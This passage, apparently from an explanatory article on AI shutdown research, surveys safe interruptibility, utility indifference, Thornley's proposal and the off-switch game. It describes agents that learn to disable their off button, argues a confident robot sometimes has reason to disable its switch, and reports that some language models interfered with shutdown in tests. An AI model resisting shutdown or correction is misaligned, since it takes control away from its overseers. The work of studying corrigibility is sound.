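| Simulation, with immediate return | 9,758 | No |

With the gradual return, the agent received as much reward as if nobody had interrupted it. But the real robot spent 263 steps away from its task, so its actual position would have earned only about 7,100 points. When the researchers moved the button and removed the penalty for being elsewhere, the agent with the immediate return learned to disable the button every time, while the agent with the gradual return still did not.

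Unlike a grid, a building full of people is hard to simulate perfectly. The agent may learn to avoid the button if the task is harder in the simulation than in reality, and to seek it if the task is easier. Riedl and Harrison haven't proved that their method always works, and they offer no guarantee for an agent that can inspect and change its own circuits or code.

### Compensating the agent

In 2015, Armstrong had proposed a simpler way to remove the loss, which is to give the agent a reward equal to what it loses. If a delivery robot expects 8 more points from its trip and someone stops it, it receives 8 points. This idea, called utility indifference, leaves the robot nothing to gain from avoiding interruption. But the amount has to be exact, because the robot would still have a reason to resist if it received 7 points, and would have a reason to get itself interrupted if it received 9.

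*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to agents that accept correction from their designers, including being switched off. According to the summary of this result in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), such a robot can at best be indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. It has no reason to leave the decision to a person.

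The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a different kind of indifference, in which an agent has preferences only between outcomes where it runs for the same length of time. A delivery robot with these preferences would rather deliver two parcels before a noon shutdown than one. But it has no preference between a shutdown at noon and one at 1 p.m., so it won't give up a parcel to delay the shutdown. To train such an agent, designers can let it repeat a task and reduce its reward each time it chooses the same running time again. Its best strategy is then to choose running times at random and do the task well whichever one it chooses. Unlike in safe interruptibility, the agent may know that a shutdown is coming.

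### Giving the agent a reason to accept being switched off

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether an agent's uncertainty about what people want can give it a positive reason to allow interruption. In their off-switch game, a robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but isn't certain what that is.

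Suppose the action is worth 10 points if it is good for the person and −20 if it is bad, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot is 70% sure that the action is good, acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point. If the robot waits and the person always decides correctly, only good actions go ahead, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. The table also shows the result for a person who decides correctly 80% of the time, and the accuracy at which waiting becomes as good as acting.

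| Robot's confidence | Act immediately | Wait, person always right | Wait, person right 80% of the time | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 4.4 | 54% |
| 90% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 82% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 98% |

The robot never has a reason to disable its off switch if the person always decides correctly, but a confident robot has one if the person makes mistakes. Disabling the switch is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a wrongly confident robot disables the switch for the same reason.

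If the robot treats the person's decision as random, then either acting or switching itself off is at least as good as waiting for that decision. The robot defers only because it can learn something about the action from the decision.

In simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified was less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. Making robots as uncertain as possible would therefore not be a good solution. The game has only one decision, and the person is the only source of information about the action's value. If there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

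### Agents that foresee interruption

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, objects that the 2016 result changes only what an agent learns after an actual interruption. An agent that understands its situation could foresee its first interruption and prevent it. *Utility indifference*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains that an agent will by default resist being switched off if it pursues goals and understands that being switched off would leave them unfulfilled. Yudkowsky adds that a sufficiently advanced agent would have no reason to keep the part of its program that makes it interruptible.

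One reply is that Orseau and Armstrong's idealised agent plans ahead and still doesn't resist interruption. It can learn that a cleaner is walking towards the button, but it plans as if it will always carry out the actions it chooses. The office robot also went to the hall when its model left out the interruptions. An agent that plans ahead comes to avoid interruption when its plans include the interruption and its goal makes the interruption a loss.

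This reply depends on keeping interruptions out of the agent's plans, which may be difficult for an agent that learns a model of everything around it. Such an agent may observe that robots stop moving when cleaners press red buttons, and predict that it would stop too. The 2016 proof doesn't cover an agent that includes this prediction in its plans.

The off-switch game and Thornley's proposal apply to agents that foresee interruption, since both change the agent's goals. In the game, the robot also has a reason to keep its off switch working, but only while it is uncertain and expects people to decide well enough. Neither approach shows how to give a real agent the right goals. In tests, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, at rates that vary widely with the model and its instructions.
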